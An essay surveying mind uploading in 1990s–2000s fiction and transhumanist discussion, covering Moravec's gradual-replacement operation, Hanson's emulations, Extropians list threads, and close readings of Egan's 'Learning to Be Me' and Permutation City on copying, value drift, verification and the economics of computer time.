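# Uploaded Minds in the Fiction of the 1990s and Early 2000s, and the Dangers It Portrayed

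## Mind uploading and its transhumanist readers before 2005

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for copying a human mind out of its brain and running it on a computer. A scanner would record the brain's cells and their connections in fine detail, and a program would then reproduce what those cells do. The resulting mind is called an upload. From about 1990, several novelists, including Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod, David Brin, Vernor Vinge and Charles Stross, treated uploading as a practical technology and worked out what might go wrong with it. Some of their keenest readers were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain, and who hoped to become uploads themselves.

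Mind uploading depends on treating a mind as a process that could run on hardware other than a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) called this view pattern identity in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. On the rival view, body identity, a person is a particular piece of matter, and even a perfect duplicate is a self-deluded impostor. Moravec compared a person to a printed sentence, whose message is the same in all ten thousand copies of a book and survives if most of them are burned.

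Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, made the same argument in a programmer's terms. If researchers learned how a small unit of brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes state as its neighbours act on it, and could take one brain apart and list every unit with its state and wiring, a computer running the whole list should respond as that brain would have. Such software, called a brain emulation, could be built by people who knew almost nothing about how thinking works. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. A de novo AI, by contrast, is written from scratch and is not based on any particular human brain.

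### Two kinds of scan, and what follows from having the file

Hanson expected people to volunteer for his scan even though it takes the brain apart. Whatever philosophers make of the upload's identity, only one claimant to the house and the marriage remains afterward. A scan that leaves the brain alive produces two claimants, the original person and a copy running on a computer who remembers lying down for the scan. Moravec mentioned such a scan in 1986 for readers who disliked surgery, and joked about disposing properly of the old body.

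Moravec argued that two running copies of a person diverge because they have different experiences. If one is destroyed at the instant of copying, nobody has died, but if both live for a year, whoever destroys one is "the murderer of a unique human being". He thought that deciding when in that year the destruction becomes murder was about as hard as deciding when a fetus becomes a person. Much of the fiction is set in this period, when the copies have begun to diverge but it is unclear whether destroying one is murder.

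An upload's other unusual powers follow from its being a program. At any instant, a running program is a long list of numbers together with a rule for computing the next list. If the computer stops applying the rule, the mind pauses without noticing. Storing the list creates a backup, which can bring the person back after a fatal accident, without memories of anything that happened since the backup was made. Loading the list into a second machine results in two people. A faster computer runs the mind faster. Neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, so Moravec saw room for a thousandfold acceleration, at which a calendar month would feel like most of a century. On a computer that runs the mind seventeen times slower than real time, an hour of experience takes seventeen hours.

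Editing an upload is harder than any of this because, unlike copying, it requires knowing which numbers do what. An upload would need that knowledge to modify itself by changing its own memories, tastes or goals. Moravec had his uploads doing this almost immediately, whereas Hanson put any substantial redesign at the far end of the upload era, when people would at last understand how the brain is organised. Hanson did see a cruder and nastier method that needed little understanding, because copies would be easy to make. Experimenters could apply the equivalent of drugs or torture to a copy, see what happened, then reload the same starting point and try something else.

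### Moravec's operation

Most of these readers started from the picture of uploading in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). In the 1986 essay, a surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons one at a time, and in the version in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the book, the surgeon replaces one thin layer of tissue at a time. People tend to remember the surgeon replacing single neurons, though.

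The patient is awake, with the skull open and numb. A robot surgeon places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain, and these map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. From the measurements the surgeon writes a program that models this layer, feeds it the same inputs as the living tissue, and tunes it until the two sets of outputs nearly match. The patient then gets a button. While it is pressed, electrodes in the hand replace the layer's signals with the program's. The patient presses and releases it repeatedly, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves the hand a fraction of a millimetre deeper to start on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and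 dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient can see again from a new body, in a style and colour the patient chose.

The procedure is slow because a sudden scan invites the complaint that the machine has made a copy and killed the patient. Here the patient never loses consciousness or even their "train of thought", so there is no obvious moment when they could be said to have died.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and objected to the button test. Losing a small part of the cortex can be very hard to notice. If each simulated layer did its job without contributing any awareness, the patient might press the button, feel nothing amiss and approve the cut. Each layer would leave less of a conscious person to detect the loss, and awareness could disappear without anyone being able to report it. This objection seems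 right as far as it goes, because the button tests only what a patient can notice and say, and on Moravec's own specification a patient who was losing awareness would go on saying that everything was fine.

Penrose's objection that an upload might have no inner life doesn't imply that it would behave differently from a person. To show that, he needed the further and much more contentious claim that conscious thought depends on physical processes no computer can simulate. Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. He also pointed out that a faithful model must act as if it feels, so many people would believe it did. Penrose's worry is decisive for someone considering being uploaded, but it matters less to everyone else, since an upload with no inner life could still take a job or fight a war.

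Others had more practical doubts. Joe Strout (1994) summarised the operation for the early web in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* and concluded, "Neat idea, but the complications here boggle the mind."

Admirers of uploading certainly wanted long life, since enough backups in enough places would make permanent death very unlikely. But Moravec's stated motive was closer to a fear of being left out. He expected machines to overtake people, and saw little point in living for aeons if one spent them "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought uploading would let people keep up, but genetic engineering would not, because an improved human would still have a brain of slow protein and so be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

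He also thought it was close. He estimated that a computer could match the retina's output with a billion instructions a second, and from that he put the whole brain at ten trillion. If progress continued at the same rate, a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, so a reader in their twenties might live to see both.

### The Extropians list

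Many such readers met on the Extropians email list, run by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in California. Members discussed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), life extension, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, cryptography and uploading, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, which describes the programmer Hal Finney as a frequent participant. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also lists Hanson, later an economist, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, among the notable members. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, and Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer and critic, posted there too.

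The transhumanist circle interested in uploading was small. In the acknowledgments to his 1994 essay, Hanson thanked Finney, Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge for comments on drafts, and said many of the underlying discussions had taken place on the list. He referred readers to a novel, Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man*, for a picture of brain scanning. The mood was optimistic. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) described Hanson's thoughts on uploading and remarked that down "isn't an Extropian direction".

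By the end of the decade Moravec's operation had become shorthand. In November 1999 the members shared a news item titled *>H/TECH: Lobster uploads*. Researchers in San Diego had taken neurons out of the circuit that moves food through a lobster's stomach, disrupting its rhythm, and had then restored the rhythm with an electronic neuron built from $7.50 of Radio Shack parts. Yudkowsky's reaction, quoted in Sandberg's reply, *Re: >H/TECH: Lobster uploads* (1999), was "Dear heavens above, they're doing a Moravec Transfer on the lobster." Jim Fehlinger, another member, answered that the circuit was a ganglion of 14 cells and probably no longer attached to a lobster. Yudkowsky (1999) conceded in the same thread, "Cancel the national emergency." Sandberg, who had also thought of Moravec when he heard of the experiment, wondered whether his own research group might get involved in something similar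 with lampreys.

Stross also took part. In April 2001 Hanson posted a scientist's argument that the brain is too complex to upload. Stross (2001) replied in *Re: Vogel says brain too complex to upload*, singling out the argument's word "nightmarish" and remarking, "Spot the dispassionate observer". "Lobsters", the story that became the opening of *Accelerando*, came out that June. Two decades after the novel appeared, Stross told AFP that the list was among the novel's inspirations, recalling "some interesting and very odd people" with a strong libertarian bent.

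Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified to learn that the list had once been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived its early years. He had thought it started in 1996. Egan's *Permutation City* came out in 1994, so the members' first reactions to it are probably lost.

### Uploads before 1990

Uploading was an old idea in science fiction by then, though how old depends on what counts. In July 2002 Broderick asked the list whether his own 1980 novel was the first to use it. Someone proposed Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, but Broderick (2002), in *Re: the upload meme in sf*, rejected it because Clarke's city only stores frozen patterns, and an upload has to run. Stross (2002), in the same thread, suggested a John Varley novelette instead. Two books from the early 1980s qualify under any definition. In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), an old woman who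 is becoming senile writes subroutines to replace each mental faculty as it fails, and means to finish before she dies. In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), the hero becomes pure information in a computer too big to fit inside his new robot body. After these, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload*, the device became a virtual cliché. Both books, however, follow a single remarkable person's escape. The fiction of the 1990s explored what happens when uploads are numerous and somebody has to pay for the hardware. The encyclopedia credits *Permutation City* with raising drawbacks as practical as a shortage of processing power, though Rucker's oversized computer had already hinted at the hardware problem.

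### Four questions

It is natural to argue that uploads would be safer than machines built from scratch, because an upload starts out as a person, with a conscience and attachments that other people already know something about. The designers of a new AI have to supply all of that themselves and may get it wrong. Hanson didn't rely on this argument. He expected peace with uploads for the same reason that short people don't rise up and kill the tall: they live, work and trade together. He thought much the same would hold for AIs. The novels raise four problems for the argument that uploads would be safer.

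One problem is that uploads can be copied. Trusting an upload means trusting a particular person, which gets difficult when there are a thousand diverging copies of her. Hanson wondered which copies the law should punish when one commits a crime. He also imagined pirates stealing a single copy and torturing millions of duplicates into slavery. An AI built from scratch would be just as easy to copy, so an upload's human origin offers no protection here, but it does mean that everybody would recognise the upload as a victim.

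Value drift is a more direct threat, since an upload is supposed to keep its human values. It means any change over time in what a mind cares about, whether the mind chose the change, fell into it or gave way to competition. Moravec's cheerful account of life after uploading illustrates this. An upload running a thousand times faster has hours to ponder what once called for an instant reaction. That could be unbearably dull, so one of the first things it edits is its capacity for boredom. Its trains of thought lengthen and it needs more memory. It can replace its own skills with other people's better ones, and the incentive to do so is "overwhelming". In the long run it remembers mostly things that happened to someone else. Each change is sensible, but nobody chooses the overall result. Moravec counted this as progress, though anyone relying on the upload's original character would want to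 know which change had ended it.

Even if uploads keep their human values, economic displacement, the loss of income or property to cheaper or better competitors, can still ruin people without any malice. A decent upload who does a lawyer's work for less still puts the lawyer out of business. Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, which would mainly benefit people who own something besides their labour.

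The last concern is that uploads might be safe but lose out to de novo AI. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) estimated that a human brain would fit into 10<sup>15</sup> bits of storage. A mind used to having a body also needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, which he guessed would take a thousand times more storage, about 10<sup>18</sup> bits in all. An equally intelligent AI could do without the simulation, so uploads competing for the same hardware would start at a large disadvantage. The way to remove that disadvantage is to edit out whatever makes uploads need more hardware, which may well include whatever made them trustworthy. Hanson left this competition out of his essay by assuming that AI would be harder to achieve than uploading. Once human-level AI became cheap, he wrote, the upload era would be over, and he found it particularly hard to see beyond that point.

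## Greg Egan's “Learning to Be Me”: a replacement trained to imitate the brain

In the short story *Learning to Be Me*, Greg Egan, an Australian writer and former programmer, imagined a machine that learns to imitate a brain by monitoring it for decades, whereas Moravec's surgeon and Hanson's scanner copy a brain part by part. *Interzone* magazine published the story in July 1990, according to AustLit, a database of Australian literature, and Egan reprinted it in his 1995 collection *Axiomatic*.

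### How the jewel learns

Nearly everyone in the story carries a small crystal computer in the skull, officially named the Ndoli Device but usually called the jewel. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain and works out its own response, but it has no control over the body. A second device, the teacher, monitors the brain through a fine golden web. Whenever the jewel's thoughts differ from the brain's, the teacher rebuilds the jewel slightly to make them match. Watching every neuron would take too much data and wiring, so the teacher samples certain critical ones. A theorem is supposed to limit the resulting error, given assumptions that nobody can disprove.

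Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when the brain starts to decline; the jewel should last a billion years. Tiny surgical robots reroute the nerves so that the jewel drives the body, and the doctors turn the teacher off. The brain stays alive in the skull for one more week while a computer compares its outgoing impulses with the jewel's. Surgeons then remove the brain and fill the space with spongy tissue that uses up oxygen and glucose but cannot think. The doctors therefore check inner activity only while the teacher is running, and only at sampled points. During the week when the jewel works without the teacher, they compare only outgoing signals.

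The jewel can be trained to imitate the brain without anyone understanding how the brain works. The narrator takes a course in crystal engineering and learns that feedback can configure a neural net (a network of simple switches with adjustable connections) to mimic almost any system without revealing how that system works. This doesn't bother his lecturer, who points out that nobody really understands how a fertilised egg turns into a human either, yet people go on having children. The jewel's builders don't even need to understand single cells, as the builders of Hanson's scanner would.

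The narrator changes his mind about the jewel several times. At fourteen he decides that he and it are one person with a spare part, like someone with two kidneys. At sixteen he is in love and can't believe a machine feels the same, so he looks for the difference in the teacher's sampling errors. His girlfriend, Eva, asks whether a teacher with half the error rate would produce a jewel "halfway" between human and machine. He then points to the biochemistry inside each neuron, which the jewel's optical switches leave out. In his twenties he talks his frightened wife, Daphne, into switching, promises to do it on the same day, and runs away from the hospital. She writes to him, "I'm exactly the person I've always been." The letter doesn't reassure him, because a jewel that had spent decades learning to be Daphne would write the same thing whether or not she had survived.

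### The teacher fails

At twenty-eight, two months before his own rescheduled operation, the narrator is ordering groceries on a screen. He decides to buy apples, but his finger presses the key for the next item, pineapples. He can't look down or cry out, and can only watch as his body drinks a glass of water and catches a train to the beach for a swim. He first thinks the jewel has seized his body, but the robots that would connect it to his nerves are not in his head yet. Lying on the sand, he works out that he is the jewel and that the teacher has broken down. He has never moved the body, and only the teacher's constant corrections made his intentions agree with what the brain was doing.

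The jewel now has a reason to cheat. If the doctors find a mismatch during the week of comparison, he expects them to restart the teacher and force him back into agreement with the brain, which he regards as murder. He therefore tries to imitate the man, but does it badly. On the day of the breakdown the man met a woman called Cathy, and he has since fallen in love with her, while the jewel feels nothing. When the operation puts the jewel in control, he is drenched in sweat within thirty seconds and assumes that he has given himself away. But the neurologist cheerfully tells him that most patients are shocked to feel no different. Cathy can see that something is wrong and puts it down to nerves. At the end of the week the surgeons destroy the brain.

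The narrator suspects that the hospital did notice. He reasons that a jewel can't match the brain for ever, because its designers deliberately left out the death of neurons, and once the two minds respond even a fraction of a second apart, the difference keeps growing. He guesses that the designers settled on a week because few jewels diverge so soon. But surgeons switch a quarter of a million people a day, so even if one case in a hundred thousand went wrong, there would be two or three victims daily. A hospital that found one could restart the teacher, which would erase the new patient and leave a traumatised brain free to talk to lawyers, or it could delete the record and destroy the only witness.

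This is a killing even by Moravec's lenient standard, since the man and the jewel had been living separate mental lives for two months. The man spent his last week as the jewel had spent the previous eight, conscious and unable to move or speak. The jewel leaves Cathy and finds that he can't feel much for the dead man. He says he has no way of knowing whether the man's inner life was "in any way comparable to my own", which is much the same as what he had said about jewels as a teenager.

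*Where Am I?* (1978), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had already told a similar story as a comedy. Scientists keep Dennett's brain in a vat, where it controls his body by radio, and build a computer duplicate called Hubert. They feed both the same signals, and for weeks the outputs agree, which "did not prove that they had succeeded in copying the brain's functional structure". Dennett switches back and forth between them and notices nothing. One day he flips the switch in the middle of a lecture, and the other mind gets control of the mouth and complains that it has been trapped for two weeks. Michael Straight (1998), in *Did Egan plagarize Daniel Dennett?*, asked other science fiction readers online about the resemblance. Egan himself replied that he must have read Dennett's piece in the early 1980s but had forgotten it, and that he probably wouldn't have written his own if he had remembered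 it. The main practical difference is that Dennett's scientists keep both minds, so the trapped one eventually gets its turn, while in Egan's world the brain is routinely destroyed.

### What the tests can verify

Some terms from later work on brain emulation make the weakness of the hospital's test easier to see. They come from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t. One rule, f, combines that state with the incoming signals I to give the next state, and another, g, turns the state into outgoing signals O:

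x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A machine simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if it also follows the brain's internal rule, f, though it may label the states differently.

In the final week the doctors compare O over one short run of I, a test that many different internal rules would pass. The teacher's years of sampling rule out many of these rules because the teacher also checks parts of x, but it samples only states that this brain has been in. If the man had never held power over anyone, the teacher would have had no chance to correct how his jewel behaves with power. The jewel will also meet situations that no brain has faced, starting with the discovery that it is a jewel. Egan's narrator responds to that discovery by trying to deceive his examiners. Perhaps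 the man would have done the same in the jewel's place (he had already run away from one operation), but nobody had any data on it.

The years of training also don't show that the jewel can learn on its own. A jewel that couldn't form memories would still agree with the brain if the teacher rebuilt it every time the brain learned something. The frequency of the teacher's corrections would be a better measure. If they had almost stopped by the age of thirty, the jewel would probably be doing its own learning. Nobody in the story mentions how often the teacher makes corrections.

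Engineers can judge the jewel only by its long record of agreement with the brain, but if they copy the brain's structure, they can check the parts of the copy. They can compare the scan with the tissue, and test the model of each type of cell against recordings from real cells. Moravec's surgeon compares each clump of neurons with its replacement before cutting. If the parts, the connections and the local rules are all right, engineers have a reason to expect the whole to behave properly in situations that nobody has tried, because the same machinery will be producing the behaviour.

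This advantage depends on knowing which details matter. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, Egan said a scan would at least have to find the trillions of connections between neurons and measure the strength of each, and might also need to record which genes were switched on in every cell. Engineers who left out something important might not find out until the upload behaved oddly. The neuroscientist Randal Koene writes in *From Structure to Self* (2025) that by January of that year researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a small worm and for fruit flies, and that the main obstacle was turning such diagrams into working emulations. If they do this by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings, the upload is again partly trained to imitate the brain. Egan went further in that direction in his novel *Zendegi* (2010), in which programmers train a partial upload from brain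 scans. Koene lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations among the open problems. Egan's jewel puts the matter more strongly, reflecting that in one sense he has been "murdered every microsecond for the last twenty-eight years".

Even a good structural copy would fall out of step with its original. The *Roadmap* points out that a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its starting state grow until the outputs no longer match. A whole brain very plausibly contains such dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation behave within the range one would expect of the original under the same noise. Egan's hospital requires an exact match, which even an excellent copy would eventually fail to maintain. But it checks for only a week, so a poor copy that had learned the original's habits well might pass.

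No comparison of this kind can establish that the patient survived. The *Roadmap* includes having a mind and preserving personal identity among its possible standards of success, but calls them hard to test and leaves them aside. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the same when he interviewed Koene about the report, and asked only about emulations that could fill a person's social role. That standard is enough for an employer, but it wasn't enough for the novelist Ken MacLeod. In the Usenet discussion that Straight began, MacLeod said he would refuse the jewel and regard people who had switched as dead. Another reader, John Novak, asked what MacLeod would do if he couldn't tell who had switched. A third, Bob Hearn, dreaded being the one who had switched, in a society that refused him rights because it didn't believe he existed. Both fears are reasonable,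 and even perfect imitation by the jewel wouldn't show which was justified.

### The argument on the Extropians list

Damien R. Sullivan (1997), in *NEWS: neurochip; LIT: Egan and uploading*, told the Extropians list on 27 November that he had just finished *Axiomatic*. He had previously encountered only uploading by scanning, and was struck by the idea of preserving identity by "bullying a neural network to conform". He had some doubts about the engineering, since the jewel would have to be much smaller than a brain and use far less power to avoid boiling the brain beside it. He added that it would not help cryonics patients. But he thought that if the jewel could match someone's words and movements for ten years, "one might presume congruence internally".

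Broderick was surprised that this was news, since he had thought the jewel was a standard device by then. Sullivan answered that he hadn't seen anyone propose it on the transhumanist lists and websites. Moravec had proposed something close to it in 1986, for people who found even a scan too invasive. His version was a portable computer, perhaps worn like glasses, that would learn to anticipate its owner's every response. Soon it would be able to fool the owner's friends on the phone, the only test Moravec mentioned. When the owner died, it would move into a mechanical body and take over the owner's life.

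A member called Mark disliked the approach. In a message quoted in Sandberg's reply, he said that a scanned duplicate which acted just like him would largely convince him, but he saw "no good reason" why the insides of a trained network should resemble his own. He therefore doubted that the network would keep acting like him once it was disconnected. Sullivan answered impatiently that Mark and the jewel were both plastic neural networks, which change with experience, and that after twenty years of receiving the same inputs the jewel gave the same outputs. "What the hell else would it resemble?" he asked. He conceded only that the jewel had probably started with a different structure, which it could change, and that "you die faster than it does".

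Mark's objection was fair for the device Sullivan described, in which the teacher corrects only outputs. But Mark hadn't read the story, which Sandberg was still recommending to him two days later, so he didn't know that Egan's teacher also samples activity inside the brain. "No good reason" is too strong for the jewel as Egan wrote it, because twenty years of varied life is demanding training, and people trust one another on much less evidence.

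Sullivan's reply has a more serious flaw, though. The brain and the jewel are both plastic, but the brain changes according to its own chemistry, while the jewel changes because the teacher rebuilds it. The switch removes the teacher, which was keeping them alike. Sullivan also treated the difference in lifespan as trivial, but Egan's narrator blames it for the jewels' drift.

The story partly supports both Sullivan and Mark. The disconnected jewel is a person who has the man's memories and terror of dying, much as Sullivan would expect, but who stops acting like the man almost at once, as Mark predicted. A scanned copy locked in the same skull would have drifted too. Mark's preference for scanning is still sound, because a copy with the right machinery should drift in ways the original might have, and twenty years of matching outputs give much weaker grounds for expecting the same of the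 jewel.

Researchers could investigate Mark's question about the jewel's insides. In August 1998, a post to the list discussed uploads inspecting their own minds and cited new work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell on measuring whether two neural networks represent things alike. The method checks whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. Egan's doctors could have run such a comparison during the final week, while they still had both the brain and the jewel.

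## Permutation City: copied people who must buy computer time

In "Learning to Be Me", hospitals destroy the brain, so only one of the two minds survives. In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), the scan leaves the original person alive. The uploads, called Copies, run at best seventeen times slower than a living brain, whereas Moravec had hoped that uploads would think a thousand times faster than people. Somebody also has to pay for the computers that run them. The novel grew out of Egan's 1992 short story "Dust" and won the John W. Campbell Award for best science fiction novel.

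In the novel, Copies are refinements of simulated bodies that medical researchers first built so that surgeons could practise on them. Programs imitate what organs such as the liver and thyroid gland do, without simulating their atoms. The brain is modelled in more detail, neuron by neuron, using scanners that can read a living person's brain without harming it.

### The fifth Copy of Paul Durham

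In June 2045 Paul Durham wakes up in his Sydney flat, remembers lying on a trolley while technicians prepared him for a scan, and realises that he is the Copy. Egan mostly calls the Copy Paul and the original Durham. Durham has already made four other Copies of himself, each of which ranted at him and then shut itself down within fifteen minutes of its own time.

They could do this because international software standards require every Copy to have an emergency exit, for purely technical reasons. A Copy has no legal rights, and the law wouldn't count its shutdown as suicide. Paul finds the right menu, puts on a simulated parachute and pulls the lever, which comes off in his hand. The pack contains a note from Durham, who explains that he felt ambivalent right up to the scan, but afterwards saw how foolish his qualms had been and hired someone to disable the exit.

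In Egan's novel, ninety-eight per cent of Copies are made from the very old and the terminally ill, most of whom had already spent millions on medical treatment. Fifteen per cent of these Copies shut themselves down, usually within hours. Among Copies of young, healthy people, whose originals are still alive, all shut themselves down. That second group must be small, since the whole world has only some thousands of Copies five years later, and Durham alone accounts for four of the failures. The contrast still makes sense, because a dying woman who wakes as a Copy had nothing better to look forward to, while Paul has lost a body, a home and a lover to his original, who still has them.

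Paul is certain that Durham would never have done this to another person, because Paul remembers being Durham. He realizes that before the scan he had told himself he was preparing for life as a Copy, but had drawn his courage from knowing that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear. After the scan, Durham was that version. He no longer had to face the Copy's terror, so he could treat it as his own weakness of will, to be overcome by "an over-literal act of self-control". But a person who locks away their own cigarettes will feel the craving themselves, while Durham would not feel the Copy's terror.

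Durham can't use Paul's consent to justify the experiment either. Paul volunteered, but he remembers counting on being able to exit if things got too bad, so he did not agree to an experiment he couldn't leave.

The first Copy was of John Vines, a Boston neurosurgeon, who ran it in 2024. Its first words were "This is like being buried alive." Vines shut it down as it asked, then ran the same scene several more times, reasoning that an exact repetition could not cause any additional distress. That is debatable, because two people in identical pain seem worse than one. The reasoning also doesn't excuse Durham, because he changed his Copies' surroundings between runs, so each run was a new experience of panic. He reran his first four Copies hundreds of times this way, looking for a distraction that would keep them from wanting to leave.

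Durham's method is gentler than the torture Hanson had imagined, but he is trying to obtain consent. Anyone who can restart a person as often as they like can keep changing the room until the person agrees to stay, then cite the agreement.

Durham is partly right about his own mind. Paul takes a shower, eats breakfast and stands in simulated sunshine, and finds that his body doesn't want to vanish. He offers to collaborate if Durham will treat him as a colleague. After a couple of days of experiments, he no longer wants to leave. The earlier Copies might also have decided to stay if they had waited longer than a quarter of an hour. That doesn't excuse Durham, who couldn't have known this when he disabled the exit.

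By then the two men have diverged. On the first morning, Paul is bitter that Durham is at home with his lover, Elizabeth. A day later he learns that Durham hasn't told her about the Copy, and his anger turns into embarrassment, as if he had been daydreaming about someone else's girlfriend. He decides that he and Durham are "irreversibly different people now" and that it would be stupid to forget it.

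Durham also runs a duplicate of Paul as a control for the experiments. At the end of a session he deletes one of them to save money, remarking that it doesn't matter which because they were identical. By Moravec's standard nobody has died, since the two Pauls had not had time to become different people. Paul can't find a flaw in the argument, but it horrifies him.

### Riemann's guilt

Thomas Riemann, one of the richest Copies, works in a simulated Frankfurt. Sixty-five years ago he killed a woman called Anna, and nobody ever suspected him. He had the surgical damage recorded in his scan file edited out, but he kept a scar on his forearm that reminds him of those days. When the memory bothers him, he tells himself that the man who committed the crime is dead and that he watched the cremation. Yet he still claims the dead man's fortune, and earlier the same day he was boasting about the foundation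 that manages it for him.

A second version of him, living in a refuge that Durham later builds, can't keep this up. According to *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a study of the novel in *Science Fiction Studies*, this Riemann relives the crime again and again and carves a mark into his skin each time. He can't see himself as "the innocent software child of the dead Thomas Riemann". His skin always heals and he can't die, so the punishment has no natural end.

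Farnell follows Penrose in doubting that a Copy could think as a human does, because it lacks a real body. But he treats Riemann as proof that a Copy in the novel can suffer. The second judgement seems sounder, because Riemann's torment comes from memory and guilt, which the scan preserved very well.

Unlike a human murderer with the same guilt, Riemann does not grow old, but as an upload he could delete it. He chooses not to, which is a large part of what makes him recognisably the same man.

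### What a year costs

Copies who don't own a computer buy computer time on an international exchange, where universities and small companies also bid. The software moves them to wherever computer time is cheapest. Peer, a poor Copy, is moved from Dallas to Tokyo during one conversation because the exchange rates have shifted.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a year of experience needs an amount of computing *b*, each unit costs *p*, and the Copy has an income of *m* a year. The number of real years that it takes to pay for one felt year is

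s = pb / m

except that s can't fall below 17, because no machine runs a Copy any faster. Take a Copy whose income just covers the top speed. One felt year takes her 17 years. If the price of computing doubles and her income stays the same, a felt year takes 34. A neighbour with twice her income would stay at 17 and notice nothing.

In Egan's future, computing has been getting more expensive for fifteen years. Moravec based his timetable for uploading on the assumption that it would keep getting cheaper, and most of Egan's Copies are betting on the same thing. Even a slow, steady price rise could limit the total time they ever experience. Suppose that prices outrun a trust fund's income by 2 per cent a year (an illustrative figure, not one from the novel). A Copy who starts at a slowdown of 17 experiences a seventeenth of a year in the first year, about 2 per cent less in the second, and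 so on. Even if she kept running forever, she would experience only about three years in total, or 1/(17 × 0.02).

Poor Copies also struggle to earn their way out of poverty. Peer runs at a slowdown of 67, so a job that takes a living person a day would take him more than two months, and few employers would wait. Slowness also isolates him. Living people who want to meet a Copy have to slow their own minds to match, and even at a slowdown of 17, an afternoon with a great-grandfather takes half a week, so most relatives send videos instead. Riemann keeps six human assistants who can switch their minds between the two speeds.

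Most living people can't afford to become Copies. Maria Deluca, a Sydney programmer with no contracts coming in, wants to buy a scan for her mother, Francesca, who is dying of liver cancer. The scan would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the file would then have to be stored until computing became cheap enough to run it. Thousands of people are already stored this way. Francesca compares the plan to cryonics, asking how many frozen corpses anyone has ever revived. She accepts that Copies are intelligent, but thinks whether one would be her is a question of definition, and she doesn't want Maria to pay for a "talking monument to my ego".

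### The rival bidder

In November 2050 a single customer buys all the computing power on the exchange. Maria, who has been using a little of it for a hobby, finds that the new price is six hundred times the most she was willing to pay. The buyer is Operation Butterfly, a project of the South-East Asian governments to steer typhoons away from populated areas. Its engineers hope to place hundreds of thousands of solar-powered pumps in the ocean to change the surface temperature by moving water between depths. Weather is chaotic, so small changes in the right places might have large effects. Before spending about sixty billion dollars on the pumps, the governments want to simulate every dangerous typhoon for three years and see what the pumps would have done.

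Large companies and armies have their own hardware, so the world carries on as usual. A few thousand Copies stop running, including Peer, who stops for more than ten hours.

He isn't worried. He didn't feel the ten-hour gap, which at his usual speed would have given him only about nine minutes of experience. He tells his friend Kate that they would be fine with one computation a year, and that the less they cost, the safer they will be. Kate thinks they will be in more danger the less anyone needs them, and she expects governments to start seizing computers by emergency decree.

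Peer is right that a pause does no harm as long as it ends. But he would feel the same if it never ended, so he can't judge from his calm whether he is safe. Kate sees that their lives now depend on the goodwill of people who have better uses for the computers.

Durham makes the same point five years after the experiments, when he comes to sell Riemann a place of safety. He says Copies and weather control will both need more computing power than the world can supply. He expects someone to point out that the computing power used to run a few dead tycoons could save tens of thousands of people from floods. Most of the public can't afford to become Copies and already think dying is the decent thing to do. Durham predicts that within about forty years governments will outlaw Copies, confiscate their trust funds and destroy the scans.

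Riemann has heard these arguments before. His foundation owns his computer outright, pays its senior lawyers almost a million a year and lobbies for Copies' rights. His advisers expect Europe to grant those rights in about ten years, which will feel like seven months to him. Publicists have helped by having a few dying children scanned every year and by sponsoring a comedy about a working-class family of Copies. Riemann says that people can build more supercomputers if weather control needs them, and that everyone will be able to have what he has when scanning costs no more than a vaccine.

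Neither man can prove his forecast. But Durham has the stronger argument on one point, because every protection Riemann lists is legal and depends on the living continuing to respect the property of the dead.

Copies in this novel are too slow to take people's jobs, which is the usual worry about cheap uploads, although the rich ones still control many large companies. The market instead pushes aside the poor Copies, because weather forecasting needs the same computers and is better funded, not because it does their work better. It is hard to blame anyone at Operation Butterfly, since typhoons kill people and the Copies survive a ten-hour pause. The danger is that a Copy has no right to computer time, even if the pause has to last a hundred years.

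### Peer and the table legs

Riemann edits his own mind cautiously. He keeps decanters of Confidence and Optimism. They alter his simulated brain directly, but he has set them up to work like brandy, with a slow warmth in the stomach. After Durham's visit he drinks some and then stops. A confident man would report Durham to his employer and have him sent for psychiatric treatment, and Riemann isn't sure he wants to be that man yet. The drink would change the judgement he needs to decide whether to drink it. In the end he pours it on the carpet.

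Peer, who was once a man called David Hawthorne, has no such scruples. He belongs to Solipsist Nation, a movement of poor Copies who have stopped caring about the outside world. Its founder wanted to take everything that people revere as human and "grind it into dust". When Peer first appears, he is climbing down an infinitely tall skyscraper, perfectly happy. He has removed his need for food, sleep, sex and company, and given himself memories of the climb that seem to stretch back forever. When Kate interrupts him, he finds that he has been there for seven minutes.

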